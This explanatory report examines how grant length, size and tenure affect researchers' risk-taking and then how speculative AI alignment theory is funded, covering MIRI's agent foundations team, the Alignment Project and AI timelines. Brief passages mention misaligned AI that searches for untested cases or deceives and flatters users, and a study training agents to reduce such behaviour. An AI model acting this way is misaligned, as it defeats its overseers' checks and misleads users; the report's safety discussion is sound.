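More than half of the professors chose riskier projects, but the share was nearly the same for short grants as for long ones. The result therefore shows how many professors like the idea of risk, but it is very little evidence about the effect of a grant's length. In an ordinary opinion poll, the same majority would look like strong support for generous grants, much as the Fast Grants poll did.

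Myers and Tham ran ten tests at once, and three of their results remain convincing after allowing for that. Longer grants and larger grants each made speed less of a priority, and larger grants also encouraged people to expand existing projects. The effect of length on speed is hardly surprising, because a later deadline gives people less reason to hurry. The effect of size on speed is more interesting, because professors could have used the extra money to hire people and finish sooner. Myers and Tham infer that much of the racing in science is for resources.

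They also conclude that smaller grants encourage professors to explore and larger ones to exploit what they already have. The evidence about exploring is weaker, because the fall in new directions with larger grants could be due to chance once the number of tests is taken into account. If the pattern is real, one explanation is that new projects need scarce resources, such as a postdoctoral researcher with the right skills. A professor can test a new idea cheaply but may struggle to spend $2 million on it. This fits loosely with the answers to another question, in which professors planned to spend a bigger share of larger grants on their own salaries and training and a smaller share on other people's salaries.

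The HHMI investigators changed topics slightly more than comparable scientists, but they also had much more money. If larger sums tend to keep professors on their existing projects, money alone is less likely to explain the change of topics. This is only weak evidence, because HHMI chose its scientists carefully and the survey covered all kinds of professors.

### Why grant length might matter only with a secure job

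On average, grant length had almost no effect on risk, so Myers and Tham used machine-learning methods to look for groups that responded differently. Of about 60 characteristics, tenure stood out. Their estimates imply that doubling a grant's length raised the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about 2.9 percentage points and lowered the share of other professors doing so by about 3.6 points.

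Myers and Tham describe this result as longer grants encouraging risk only among tenured professors. That description is accurate but omits that more than half of the difference between the groups comes from the other professors becoming less interested in risk. The difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise among tenured professors is less certain. By a rough calculation, it could be anywhere from almost nothing to 5.5 points.

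They call job security and grant length complements, meaning that each has more effect when the other is present. They explain that professors without tenure face a review too soon for a longer grant to help. On average, those on the tenure track had about two and a half years left before their tenure decision, and those off it had contracts of about the same length. An assistant professor with a ten-year grant could lose her job in year three, with most of the money unspent.

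This fits Manso's theory if we distinguish the job from the grant. In his model's numerical example, adding a third period made exploring more attractive even to a worker the employer could fire for failing. But that period extended the job as well as the work, whereas a longer grant extends only the funding, and a tenure committee can still end the job on the original date.

The explanation accounts for why untenured professors ignored the extra years, but not why they became less interested in risk. Perhaps they were thinking about the yearly budget. The survey fixed the total amount, so $500,000 spread evenly over ten years provides $50,000 a year, compared with $250,000 a year over two. The smaller yearly sum may discourage someone who needs results soon. The drop in interest could also be partly due to chance.

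Tenure may not be the cause of the difference either, because Myers and Tham randomised the grants but not who had tenure. Tenured professors are usually older, better known and better equipped, and any of these could make them more willing to take risks with a long grant. Professors outside the tenure track seem to have responded least, but many of them do different work from assistant professors awaiting a tenure decision.

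Tenured professors were also more willing to take risks whatever the grant's terms. With an average grant, about 59 per cent of them would choose riskier projects, compared with 47 per cent of those without tenure. This 12-point gap is much larger than the effect of doubling a grant's length. Tenure may encourage risk, but the gap could also arise because confident people are more likely to get tenure or because professors grow bolder with age.

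The ERC study seems to show the opposite, since early-career winners published more novel work relative to losers and established winners did not. But it compared winners of a large grant with unsuccessful applicants, whereas the survey compared longer grants with shorter ones. A young scientist may gain a lot from getting a grant and little from having the same money for two more years.

Some researchers do say that insecure jobs make them cautious. Science|Business' *Survey of UK researchers finds that precarious employment leads to conservative science* describes a report based on responses from around 350 academics in British geography. One respondent felt pressure to work on topical issues and had lost weeks of writing and thinking time to applications. Johanne Bruun, a geographer at the University of Birmingham who helped write the report, says insecure careers discourage ambitious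 work in three ways. People move towards subjects with jobs, which in geography means climate and the environment. They avoid research that might seem too radical or political. They also feel they have to accept every request to teach, publish or speak, which leaves little time to think.

This testimony describes how insecurity feels but does not measure its effect on research. The account gives no comparison with the topics that permanently employed geographers chose, and people with bad experiences of short contracts may have been more likely to respond. The report says only that the pressure to find a job "may push" geographers towards safe subjects, which is a weaker claim than the headline's. But if Bruun is right, that would help explain the American result, because a longer grant would not remove the need to look attractive to the next employer.

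### How small the effects are

Myers and Tham estimated what would happen if a grant became 30 per cent longer and 15 per cent smaller, roughly the difference between a MIRA and an R01. Among all professors, the share choosing any given option would change by no more than about 1 percentage point. The estimated share choosing riskier projects rises from 59 to 60 per cent among tenured professors and falls from 47 to 45 per cent among the rest. On the same estimates, HHMI's change from five years to seven would raise the share of tenured professors choosing riskier projects by about 1.4 percentage points. Even the most extreme grants in the survey would shift most choices by little more than 10 points.

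One reason for the small effects is that lengthening a grant here left the total amount unchanged, whereas funders often pay for the extra years. Doubling both the length and the amount, which keeps the yearly budget constant, would raise the share choosing riskier projects by about 2 percentage points among all professors and roughly 4 among the tenured. This is closer to what a funder would mean by longer support, but the effects are still modest.

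Because everyone had to choose exactly two options, a drop in one priority can also look like a rise in another. Suppose a professor ranks speed first, expanding her current project second and taking more risk third. If a longer grant makes speed her lowest priority, risk moves into her top two, even though she is no keener on it than before. This might explain part of the rise in tenured professors choosing risk.

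### How much money an extra year is worth

In a second experiment, Myers and Tham asked the same professors to imagine a donor offering a choice between two grants. One lasted two to five years and had a stated value. The other lasted six to ten years, and the professors named the amount that would make it equally attractive. On average, the shorter grant was worth $782,000 and lasted three and a half years. For an eight-year grant, professors named an average of $607,000. They were therefore willing to give up about $175,000 for four and a half more years, or roughly $39,000 per additional year.

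To compare grants of different sizes, Myers and Tham assume that a grant of A dollars over D years has a value to the researcher of

v = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ).

Here α measures how much the researcher values grants in general, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they give to money compared with time. If γ were 0.5, making a grant 1 per cent larger would be worth as much as making it 1 per cent longer, and if γ were 1, the length would not matter.

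The estimate of γ is 0.77 for the whole sample, and up to 0.85 without the tenth of respondents who would give up the most money for a longer grant. Myers and Tham round it to 0.8, which makes 1 per cent more money worth four times as much as 1 per cent more time (0.8/0.2). With 0.77 the ratio is about 3.3. For a grant of average size, an extra year is worth between $34,000 and $57,000, depending on the sample, so their summary figure of about $50,000 is reasonable.

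Take a professor with $500,000 to spend over four years. With γ at 0.8, the five-year grant that she would like equally well is worth X, where

X^0.8 × 5^0.2 = 500,000^0.8 × 4^0.2.

Solving this gives X = 500,000 × (4/5)^0.25, or about $473,000. She would give up $27,000, just over 5 per cent of the money, for 25 per cent more time.

That seems a low price for an extra year, but the year brings no extra money. It only lets her spread the same $500,000 over five years instead of four, so the figure measures the value of a later deadline. A fifth year at the same $125,000 a year would raise the grant to $625,000, which under the formula is 25 per cent better than the original. Professors who care little about a deadline may still care a lot about how long their funding will continue.

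### Who would rather have the money

Myers and Tham predict that researchers whose work needs a lot of capital, such as expensive equipment, will have a particularly strong preference for money over time, because the usefulness of extra spending in a single year falls more slowly for them. In a simplified version of their model, a researcher who spends a dollars in a year produces a^κ, and the usefulness of extra money falls more slowly when κ is closer to 1.

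Suppose the researcher has one unit of money for one year and can have either a second unit or a second year. The second unit adds 2^κ − 1 to output. The second year lets the researcher spend half a unit in each year, which adds 2 × (½)^κ − 1. If κ is 0.5, both options add 0.41. If κ is 0.8, as it might be in a laboratory that can always use another machine, the extra money adds 0.74 and the extra year only 0.15.

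The survey weakly supports the prediction. Myers and Tham used the funding researchers expected to get, and the time they spent trying to get it, to judge how much capital they needed. The third with the lowest needs had a γ of 0.750, compared with 0.785 for the third with the highest. An extra year was therefore worth about $63,000 to the first group and $52,000 to the second, and the difference is only about twice its standard error. γ also varied little between fields, from 0.740 in the humanities to 0.782 in the natural sciences. Even humanities scholars, who often need little equipment, valued 1 per cent more money nearly three times as much as 1 per cent more time.

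The difference between good and bad fundraisers was larger. The most successful would give up about $47,000 for an extra year, and the least successful about $72,000. That makes sense if a long grant partly insures people who might not find another. But the result may not be robust, because five months earlier Tham and Myers gave a presentation that listed less effective fundraisers among those with the strongest preference for money.

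Risk-averse researchers also placed a higher value on time, at $63,000 a year compared with $52,000 for the least risk-averse. Long but smaller grants meant to encourage risk could therefore appeal slightly more to cautious people. Myers and Tham think a grant's terms probably matter more by affecting who applies than by changing how the winners work. The treatment effects are small, but so are most of these differences in preferences, and the study did not measure whether anyone would change where they applied.

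Myers and Tham estimate that MIRA offered funding for about 30 per cent longer in return for 10 to 20 per cent less money. By their formula, the average professor would accept a cut of only 6 to 8 per cent for that much extra time. Yet many scientists chose MIRA, probably because its freedom and better odds of renewal helped to make up for the lost money. The imaginary grants did not vary freedom or the odds of renewal, so the formula leaves out their value.

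### One grant and a career of secure support

Stated intentions are better evidence about risk than publications in one respect: they include projects that would fail and never reach a journal, which the studies of hit papers and novelty all miss. But respondents could say they would take more risks without having to do so, and they had to decide for themselves what "riskier" meant. Even a professor who sincerely plans to be bold may change her mind when a doctoral student needs a safe thesis topic.

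Exaggeration should not bias the comparison between grants much, because people who like to sound adventurous were equally likely to see a short grant or a long one. Inattention is a bigger worry, because if many respondents barely looked at the terms, the survey would understate how much the terms matter. Myers and Tham checked some respondents' stated salaries against public records and found a correlation of about 0.75. This suggests that they answered honestly, but it doesn't show that they thought carefully about an imaginary grant.

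The effects look far smaller than those attributed to HHMI's support, but the two results are measured in different units and can both be right. HHMI offered a package of support, while the survey varied only the size and length of a single grant, with no promise of another.

A single grant leaves most of a scientist's incentives unchanged, because the holder still needs to win the next grant, impress colleagues and help students find jobs. Someone who expected secure support for a whole career might choose problems differently, and we can't estimate that effect by adding up small responses to single grants. Still, even the smallest hypothetical grant would have been a large change for most respondents, since the median respondent had only about $5,000 a year in guaranteed research money.

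A later study looks at what guaranteed funding would do to researchers' time. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used answers from 4,003 people in the same survey. These professors expected to work 48.6 hours in an average week, with 18.5 hours on research and 4.5 on raising money. In the model, a researcher's budget and output are

B = B₀ + G + φF and Y = α × B^k × R^(1−k).

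B₀ is a small minimum budget, G is guaranteed funding, F is time spent on fundraising, and φ is the money raised per hour of fundraising. R is time spent on research, α is the researcher's productivity, and k is how much the work depends on money. When G rises, another hour of fundraising becomes less useful because the researcher already has more money, and another hour of research becomes more useful because more money supports it. Researchers therefore move time from fundraising to research, although they may also take some of that time as leisure.

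The survey averages show roughly how large this shift could be. Professors expected to raise about $94,000 a year, or $21,000 for each weekly hour of fundraising. A guarantee of $50,000 a year would replace what they raise in about 2.4 hours a week. If they kept their budgets the same and spent all of that time on research, their research hours would rise by 13 per cent. The model implies a smaller shift, because people would use some of the guarantee to increase their budgets. Even if professors gave up fundraising altogether, their research time would rise by at most about a quarter on average.

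Professors do seem to value guaranteed funding partly because it saves them time. Bertolotti and colleagues asked professors how much salary they would give up for more of this funding. The median answer was 10 cents per dollar, or about $5,000 a year for an extra $250,000 over five years. Those who expected to spend more time on fundraising were willing to give up more. These answers are hypothetical too.

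Bertolotti and colleagues also estimate that moving guaranteed funding and administrative duties between researchers could raise total scientific output by about 160 per cent. They treat this as a plausible upper bound, and they infer researchers' productivity from what the researchers say they would pay for research money. Their model leaves out changes in the kinds of projects researchers choose. If guaranteed funding gave a professor two more hours a week for research, she might spend them on a risky project or on finishing another safe paper.

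## How speculative alignment theory is paid for

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Much of it consists of experiments on existing AI models. Speculative alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical part, whose results nobody can yet check by experiment. Some of the people who work on it are professors. Professors rarely have much guaranteed research money, but most have a university job to fall back on. Other theorists have neither guaranteed funding nor a university job, and live on short grants, donations or salaries from small nonprofits.

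### What the theorists are trying to find out

Agent foundations is the study of the basic principles of how an intelligent system reasons and pursues goals. It has long been associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) writes that his main question in this area is when an AI system that can rewrite itself will preserve the properties that make it safe, even if it changes nearly everything else. He thinks the difficulty is trust. A system that designs a successor more intelligent than itself can't predict in detail what the successor will do, so it has to rely on general reasons to trust it, such as an understanding of the successor's goals.

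Mathematical logic shows how hard this can be. Suppose a system acts only when it can prove from certain axioms that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't foresee every action the successor will take, so it needs a general assurance. For every statement S of the form "this action is safe", it has to prove

if the axioms prove S, then S is true.

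Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, shows that axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove this statement, it is true" only for statements they already prove. An AI system might build a successor that uses the same axioms and takes only actions it can prove safe. The system could approve that successor in general only if the axioms proved every action safe, including the dangerous ones. It could give the successor weaker axioms, but each generation could then prove less than the last.

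Real AI systems don't choose their actions by formal proof, so theorists look for other conditions that would justify trust. Experimenters could let an existing system design successors and see how those successors behave. They would learn something about that system, but not whether a much more capable one would preserve the same properties. They would also need to know what to measure, and Demski thinks confusion about basic concepts, such as human values, is still the main obstacle to progress in AI safety.

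The learning-theoretic agenda starts from the mathematics of learning. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* gives its aim as proving that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. Kosoy pursues it with Alex Appel in a two-person group, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL).

Part of the agenda concerns traps, meaning mistakes that nobody can undo. Standard learning theory often guarantees that a learner will eventually do well because it can try each option and recover from the bad ones. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one harmless and one that destroys it, with nothing to show which is which. If it presses one to find out, it has a 50% chance of being destroyed, whatever its learning method. A guarantee therefore requires further assumptions, for example that someone can warn the machine.

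Another part concerns settings with several agents. A standard learner assigns probabilities to a list of possible worlds, and the usual proofs require the true world to be on the list. That may be impossible if the world contains another agent that is as complex as the learner and is trying to predict it. Kosoy's approach lets the learner work with incomplete descriptions of the world and prepare for the worst case that fits them.

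Some of this work may become testable fairly soon. Kosoy hopes that one line of it will explain why neural networks perform so well on cases that weren't in their training data, and researchers could test such an explanation on existing networks. But no current experiment can settle whether a method would keep a far more capable system safe. Theorists do get some feedback from other mathematicians, who can check their proofs, though nobody can yet check whether the assumptions will fit the systems that companies eventually build.

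Some university projects have a similar problem. Stanford professor Benjamin Van Roy plans to build a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E Faculty Among AI Alignment Project Awardees*. Researchers may be able to test parts of the model on small systems, but they can't safely create the catastrophic case to check the model's predictions.

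Supporters of theory think this is why proofs are worth having. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises UK AISI (the AI Security Institute, a British government body) on its grants, argues that provable guarantees suit problems where a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure. A capable system may search for the one case its designers forgot to test, but a proof covers every case that satisfies its assumptions. The argument is good if the assumptions are realistic, which experiments can't yet confirm.

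### Grants from the Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic. OpenAI joined later. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The funders shortlisted 101 and chose 60, or about one application in 13. Van Roy was among the winners, as were the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

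UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports grants of between £50,000 and £1 million each, totalling just over £27 million. The average was about £450,000, which is a large sum for a theorist who needs no laboratory.

The grants are much less generous with time. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects that AISI funds directly and six to 24 months for the programme in general. Even 24 months is shorter than a typical NIH R01 grant. The four-to-six-month figure is not a strict limit, but a postdoctoral researcher may need months just to move and start work. AISI lets applicants include recruitment in their timetables. It will also pay doctoral students for project work, but does not intend to fund a full four-year doctorate.

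The funders pay monthly in arrears, after the researcher reports on agreed milestones. In exceptional cases they may make one payment in advance. Monitoring typically includes monthly calls with an AISI expert. If the researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. If the researcher can't complete the project, the funders hold a review and may stop paying or ask for some of the money back, unless there are valid reasons for the failure.

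UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also lists five tests that applicants have to pass: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. Feasibility requires a clear method and a realistic timetable, and actionability requires tangible outputs and a plan for getting them used. AISI says it has no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits, and the list of winners suggests that this is true.

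The tests may still favour some kinds of theory over others. An economist with an established method can promise a model in month four and a paper in month twelve, but someone who expects to spend a year looking for the right definition of trust has no obvious milestones. The funders would probably accept a proof that an approach can't work, since a research paper counts as an output, but a year of ideas that never became theorems would be harder to report.

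A researcher who wanted to switch questions would presumably need the funders' consent, because payments depend on milestones for the original question. AISI does not negotiate its standard agreement, although UK AISI's *How to apply* notes that other coalition members may set different terms.

Researchers also could not count on a second grant. When AISI announced the winners, it promised another round for the summer of 2026, and in March its *Our priority research areas* still gave that date. By August AISI had changed its plans and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

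All this matters less to a professor who keeps the same job when the grant ends. AISI also welcomes independent researchers, and usually pairs them with an organisation that can receive and manage the grant. The grant may be an independent researcher's whole income.

### Small groups and independent researchers

Kosoy reports that CORAL, a small theory group, spent about $400,000 in a year, with money from five sources: the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (a British government funder), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), MIRI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The LTFF and MIRI funded Kosoy personally rather than the group. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw decides which of them chooses where the money goes, so a group can hardly plan on receiving money this way again.

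Kosoy also sought money on Manifund, a website where projects ask for funding, to employ a third researcher for about a year. The request had closed by March 2026 with nothing raised. This does not prove that funders had lost interest in the agenda, since she could have asked elsewhere. But money for her work had been uncertain before. In 2024, the Israeli nonprofit ALTER lacked full funding for its own core work and was applying for more, partly to support hers (ALTER, 2024).

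The LTFF is one of the main funders that pay individuals directly. Its grants usually seem to last a year, even for people with good records, and it has asked established organisations to apply no more than once a year unless they have a significant reason. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is much larger. The biggest organisations it supports have reportedly received new money every two to four years. These descriptions come from grantees and others who debated the subject in 2023, and practice may have changed since.

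| Form of support | Usual length | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, paid directly by AISI | 4–6 months recommended | No similar round likely in 2026 |
| Alignment Project in general | 6–24 months recommended | No similar round likely in 2026 |
| LTFF grant to an individual | About a year | New application |
| Coefficient Giving grant to a large organisation | 2–4 years | New decision by the funder |
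| Job at a research nonprofit | No typical figure known | Depends on the employer's money and strategy |
| Tenured professorship | Until retirement | The salary continues when a grant ends |

There are no known figures on how many alignment theorists hold each kind of post, what they typically earn or how often their grants are renewed. There are also none on how often they change topic, so nobody can say whether those with longer support explore more.

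### How MIRI's theorists lost their jobs

A job at a nonprofit that believes in the research may be less secure than it looks next to a one-year grant, because the nonprofit's priorities can change. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI made agent foundations its focus in 2013 but put more of its effort into engineering-heavy research from 2017. In that update, MIRI made policy and communications its top priority. The agent foundations team had already outlasted the 2017 change.

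MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that by 2024 its leaders had become more pessimistic that humanity would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. In June MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and championed it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they came to doubt that this type of work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI praised the team's research and did not fault anyone's performance. Its leaders considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group whose money MIRI would administer, but decided to part ways with the team.

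A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. MIRI had about two years' funding in reserve at the end of 2024, according to a summary of its annual update (MIRI, 2024), although cutting the team will have helped the reserves last longer.

One reader objected that a halt to AI development would be useful only if somebody used the extra time, so MIRI should keep supporting the research that needed it. Someone at MIRI replied that it still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it. The person replying still thought it good that the work existed. Slow research does become more valuable if a long pause is likely. But MIRI could reasonably have believed that others might pay for theory, and that its own money would do more good trying to bring about a pause.

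Demski's account shows how the change affected one researcher. In August 2024 he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet secured a grant. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to the discussions that led to the decision and then to applications. He set up a page on Patreon, a site for regular donations, because he preferred support from people who valued his work to repeatedly justifying it in grant applications.

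One person soon signed up to give $500 a month. A commenter suggested adding a $10,000-a-month option, which they said was enough for a full researcher's salary. Demski would have needed 20 supporters at $500 to raise that much. He didn't expect Patreon to become his main source of income.

He stayed with agent foundations, partly because several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to, but he wanted to work more openly. Some of MIRI's research had been secret, and he thought this had slowed it down because it didn't get the feedback that public research gets. He planned to publish more and to open some of his research calls to the public.

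Some of the others looked for a new organisation to host them. Someone helping them had at first thought MIRI's decision a serious mistake and drafted an open letter against it. After talking to the team, this person concluded that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, where they could raise money and set their agenda without depending on leaders who had little hope for their work. Most seemed likely to find a host, but they had not yet agreed on a leader or a shared research plan. Another commenter thought they should not try too hard to agree on a plan, because they might explore more by working separately.

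These accounts date from the first weeks after the split, too early to tell whether independence led to better research. But they show that a theorist can lose their job because an employer changes its forecast of AI progress, even when the employer still admires the work.

### The argument over longer grants

Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that funders connected with effective altruism offer grants of two to five years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it pays for much of this research. Carey argued that some people had to apply every year even though they had never had an application refused. Longer grants, he said, would save applicants and funders time and let researchers plan further ahead. He thought the greatest benefit would be career security, which people value more as they get older or have children, and that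 providing it might be cheaper than raising salaries.

A critic replied that job security has drawbacks that are hard to see. In the critic's view, the places that offer the most security, such as governments, universities with tenured professors and big technology companies, were the least productive per person. A funder that commits $300,000 to a senior researcher for three years can't use that money to support a better newcomer in the second or third year. Many funders also don't have several years of money in the bank, and their donors complain if they build up reserves.

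The claim about productivity is weak. The critic offered no data for it, and other participants pointed to research suggesting that insecurity harms productivity and health. The argument about newcomers is better, because promising money to one person ties up funds that could go to another. But short grants exclude people too. One participant had given up grant-funded work largely because of the insecurity, and others noted that parents and people with mortgages may never apply.

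Part of the disagreement was about what security means. The critic pointed out that most American employees can lose their jobs at any time, and saw this as one reason the country is productive. Someone replied that many people would prefer a job with two weeks' notice to a one-year contract, even though the contract gives them about 50 more weeks of legal protection. An ordinary job continues by default, but a grant ends unless somebody renews it.

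Participants reported waiting three to six months for decisions from many funders, although the LTFF's median was reportedly about four weeks. A researcher on a one-year grant who wants no gap in income may therefore have to apply for the next grant halfway through the year, with only six months of work to show. One researcher misjudged how much money was available, applied too late, and had to stop safety research for a time. Some recipients of Open Philanthropy's money also complained that they didn't know what they had to achieve to get more, so even a longer grant could leave them unsure about the next.

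Another participant made an argument that applies especially well to theory. Suppose a tenth of projects are very valuable, a tenth are very easy to explain to a funder, and the two qualities are unrelated. Only one project in a hundred has both, so a funder who insists on both will turn down nine out of ten of the most valuable projects. The participant proposed giving motivated people a basic income for several years and letting them choose their own work. As the participant acknowledged, the calculation depends on the two qualities being unrelated. If valuable projects are usually easier to explain, the funder will miss far fewer of them. The proposal also leaves open how a funder should pick the right people when their best work is hard to judge.

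Several proposals were compromises between one-year and five-year grants. The critic suggested monthly grants that continue by default while the researcher sends regular updates. That would make renewal easier, but a theorist with nothing to report for several months might feel less secure than before. Someone else proposed longer grants that either side could end with an agreed period of notice, so that a funder could move its money to a newcomer without cutting anyone off suddenly.

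A funder could also taper its support, for example by following a $1 million grant with an automatic $200,000 the year after. HHMI did something similar when it funded investigators for two more years after deciding to drop them. Even a few months' pay after being refused further funding would give a theorist time to look for another post without abandoning the research.

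## What the findings imply for speculative alignment theory

No known study of tenure or long grants included alignment theorists, so the findings apply to them only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for the most encouraging result, the near doubling of top papers among HHMI investigators. HHMI chose people with proven records, in a field where researchers test ideas by experiment, and paid for large laboratories. A funder of alignment theory can offer the same terms but can't reproduce those conditions.

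### How far the HHMI comparison holds

Most alignment theorists have much shorter records than the scientists HHMI appointed, and MIRI kept some of its work secret, so a funder choosing among them knows less than HHMI's reviewers did. If much of HHMI's success came from picking the right people, as seems likely, a funder who copies HHMI's contract without that information will miss much of the benefit.

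HHMI investigators also got advice from eminent biologists, but good advice is harder to find in alignment theory. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "crisp" research tasks, such as checking a proof, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Deciding which lines of research deserve money is a fuzzy task, and the paper counts it among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of its examples of expert error is the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light. A panel of eminent physicists in 1880 would probably have favoured research that assumed the aether existed. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea, but alignment theorists can't yet run an experiment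 that would expose a similar mistake.

Alignment theory is more like mathematics and economics than biology. Those are two of the five disciplines in which American professors published less after tenure, while laboratory scientists kept up their output. A funder should therefore expect secure theorists to write fewer papers. They might be working on harder problems, but the long decline in economists' highly cited papers looked more like the result of less effort and less luck. The effect should be weaker for a five-year post than for tenure, because the holder still has to find another job afterwards.

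In the survey by Myers and Tham, longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. The result for untenured professors is discouraging, but it may not apply to independent theorists, although nobody has asked them. Unlike untenured professors, many independent theorists have no job apart from the grant, so a longer grant also keeps them employed for longer. That is closer to the extra period in Manso's model, which made exploring more attractive.

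Independent theorists need little equipment, which should make them value time more. But their salaries often come from grants, which Myers and Tham expect to make people care more about money. When they combined five such characteristics into one score, the fifth of professors with the weakest predicted preference for money valued an extra year at about $71,000, and the fifth with the strongest at about $44,000. It isn't clear which group a theorist would resemble. Spreading $120,000 over two years instead of one would also halve an independent theorist's yearly pay, so a longer grant is useful to them mainly if it comes with more money.

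If HHMI's results came partly from bigger laboratories, funding theorists would not bring that part of the benefit. But supporting a theorist for five years at $120,000 a year costs $600,000, while one HHMI investigator may have received roughly $1 million in a single year. A funder can therefore afford to be wrong about theorists more often than HHMI could about biologists.

### Judging work that nobody can test

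An experimenter whose idea fails usually has data, code or equipment to show for it. A theorist who spends a year on a definition that turns out to be useless may have only a few pages of notes, and may be hard to distinguish from a theorist who did very little.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 90 of 100 researchers work hard, but 63 of them get no publishable result, and the other ten do nothing. The funder sees 73 people without a paper. In an experimental field, perhaps 50 of the 63 would leave records showing that they worked, so the funder would be unsure about only 23 people. In theoretical work there may be no such records, and the funder then has to treat all 73 alike. It can either keep funding them all, including the ten who did nothing, or drop them all, including the 63 who did what it wanted.

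Registered Reports partly solve this problem for experimenters, because a journal agrees to publish a study based on its design, before anyone knows the result. Gross and Bergstrom think such schemes may help mathematical and theoretical work less than surveys, clinical trials and replications. That seems right, because a theorist who could describe the proof in advance would already have done most of the work.

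In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the problem disappears if the funder can see effort. A distant funder can't see how hard a theorist works, but colleagues who share an office and argue over drafts usually can. This is a reason to place secure theorists in groups instead of paying them to work alone, though the arrangement relies on colleagues being willing to report a friend who has stopped trying.

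Idleness may not even be the main problem. A theorist can work hard, prove correct theorems and still make no AI system safer, because the assumptions don't fit real systems. Neither the theorist nor the funder may find out for years. The example used earlier for Manso's model assumed that the worker always knew whether the first attempt had succeeded. If the worker instead misreads a share m of results, taking successes for failures and failures for successes, the expected number of successes from exploring is

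1.016 − 0.32m,

compared with 1.00 from playing safe. Exploring stops being worthwhile once the worker misreads more than 5 per cent of results. The margin in that example was deliberately thin, and a more promising idea or a longer job would leave room for more mistakes. Even so, job security can't make up for feedback that is mostly noise.

A clear test would also let a funder pay for results and ignore effort. Azoulay and Li give the example of Netflix, which in 2006 offered $1 million for a better film recommendation algorithm and attracted more than 2,000 teams. Netflix could measure every entry by its prediction error. A funder could offer a similar prize for proving a conjecture in alignment theory, but not for a theory that would keep a future AI system safe, because no one knows how to score such a theory.

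Citations are a poor substitute for such a score. They measure how much other researchers use a paper, and researchers who share a mistaken assumption will build on one another's work. In a small field, a few researchers can also sway the counts. If a field produces 40 papers a year, the top 5 per cent is two papers, and one active group can determine which two. A proof that a popular approach can't work might be the most useful safety paper of the decade, yet attract few citations because people stop working on the subject.

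Novelty scores have a different weakness. A paper that applies an obscure branch of mathematics to AI will score highly even if the mathematics is irrelevant to safety. If secure support doubled the number of highly cited or novel papers in alignment theory, nobody could still say how much safer that would make AI.

### Will secure posts pay off in time?

HHMI investigators began to outperform comparable scientists four to five years after appointment. If the same delay applied to a theorist who started at the end of 2026, the benefit would begin to appear around 2031.

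The delay could be shorter for theory, since theorists don't have to build a laboratory and can put a paper online the day they finish it. It could also be much longer. Eleven years after MIRI made agent foundations its focus, its leaders still didn't expect quick results.

Forecasts of AI progress differ on whether 2031 is soon enough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median expert forecast of 2050 for artificial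 general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100.

These dates refer to different events. The institute's definition is especially demanding, requiring AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. OpenAI's date is a goal, and companies often miss their goals.

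How much it matters if 2031 is too late depends on the reason. If a company has already deployed a dangerous system by then, a later theory is worthless. If AI systems have become better theorists than people, the human work may be redundant, but it will have done no harm, and the AI systems may even build on it.

A rough calculation shows how much the decision depends on how long human theory will stay useful. Suppose secure support produces three times as much useful theory as short grants for the same money, but only after five years, while short grants produce theirs almost at once. Secure support is then the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that human theory will still be useful in 2031. If Clark's event would end the usefulness of human theory, his estimate implies a chance of no more than about 40 per cent, while the views of the institute's experts imply a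 much higher one. The factor of three is a guess, and the studies of tenure and grants don't support a figure that large for theorists.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some alignment research well when someone can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery of the user, in small language models. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them and compared scores on several public tests.

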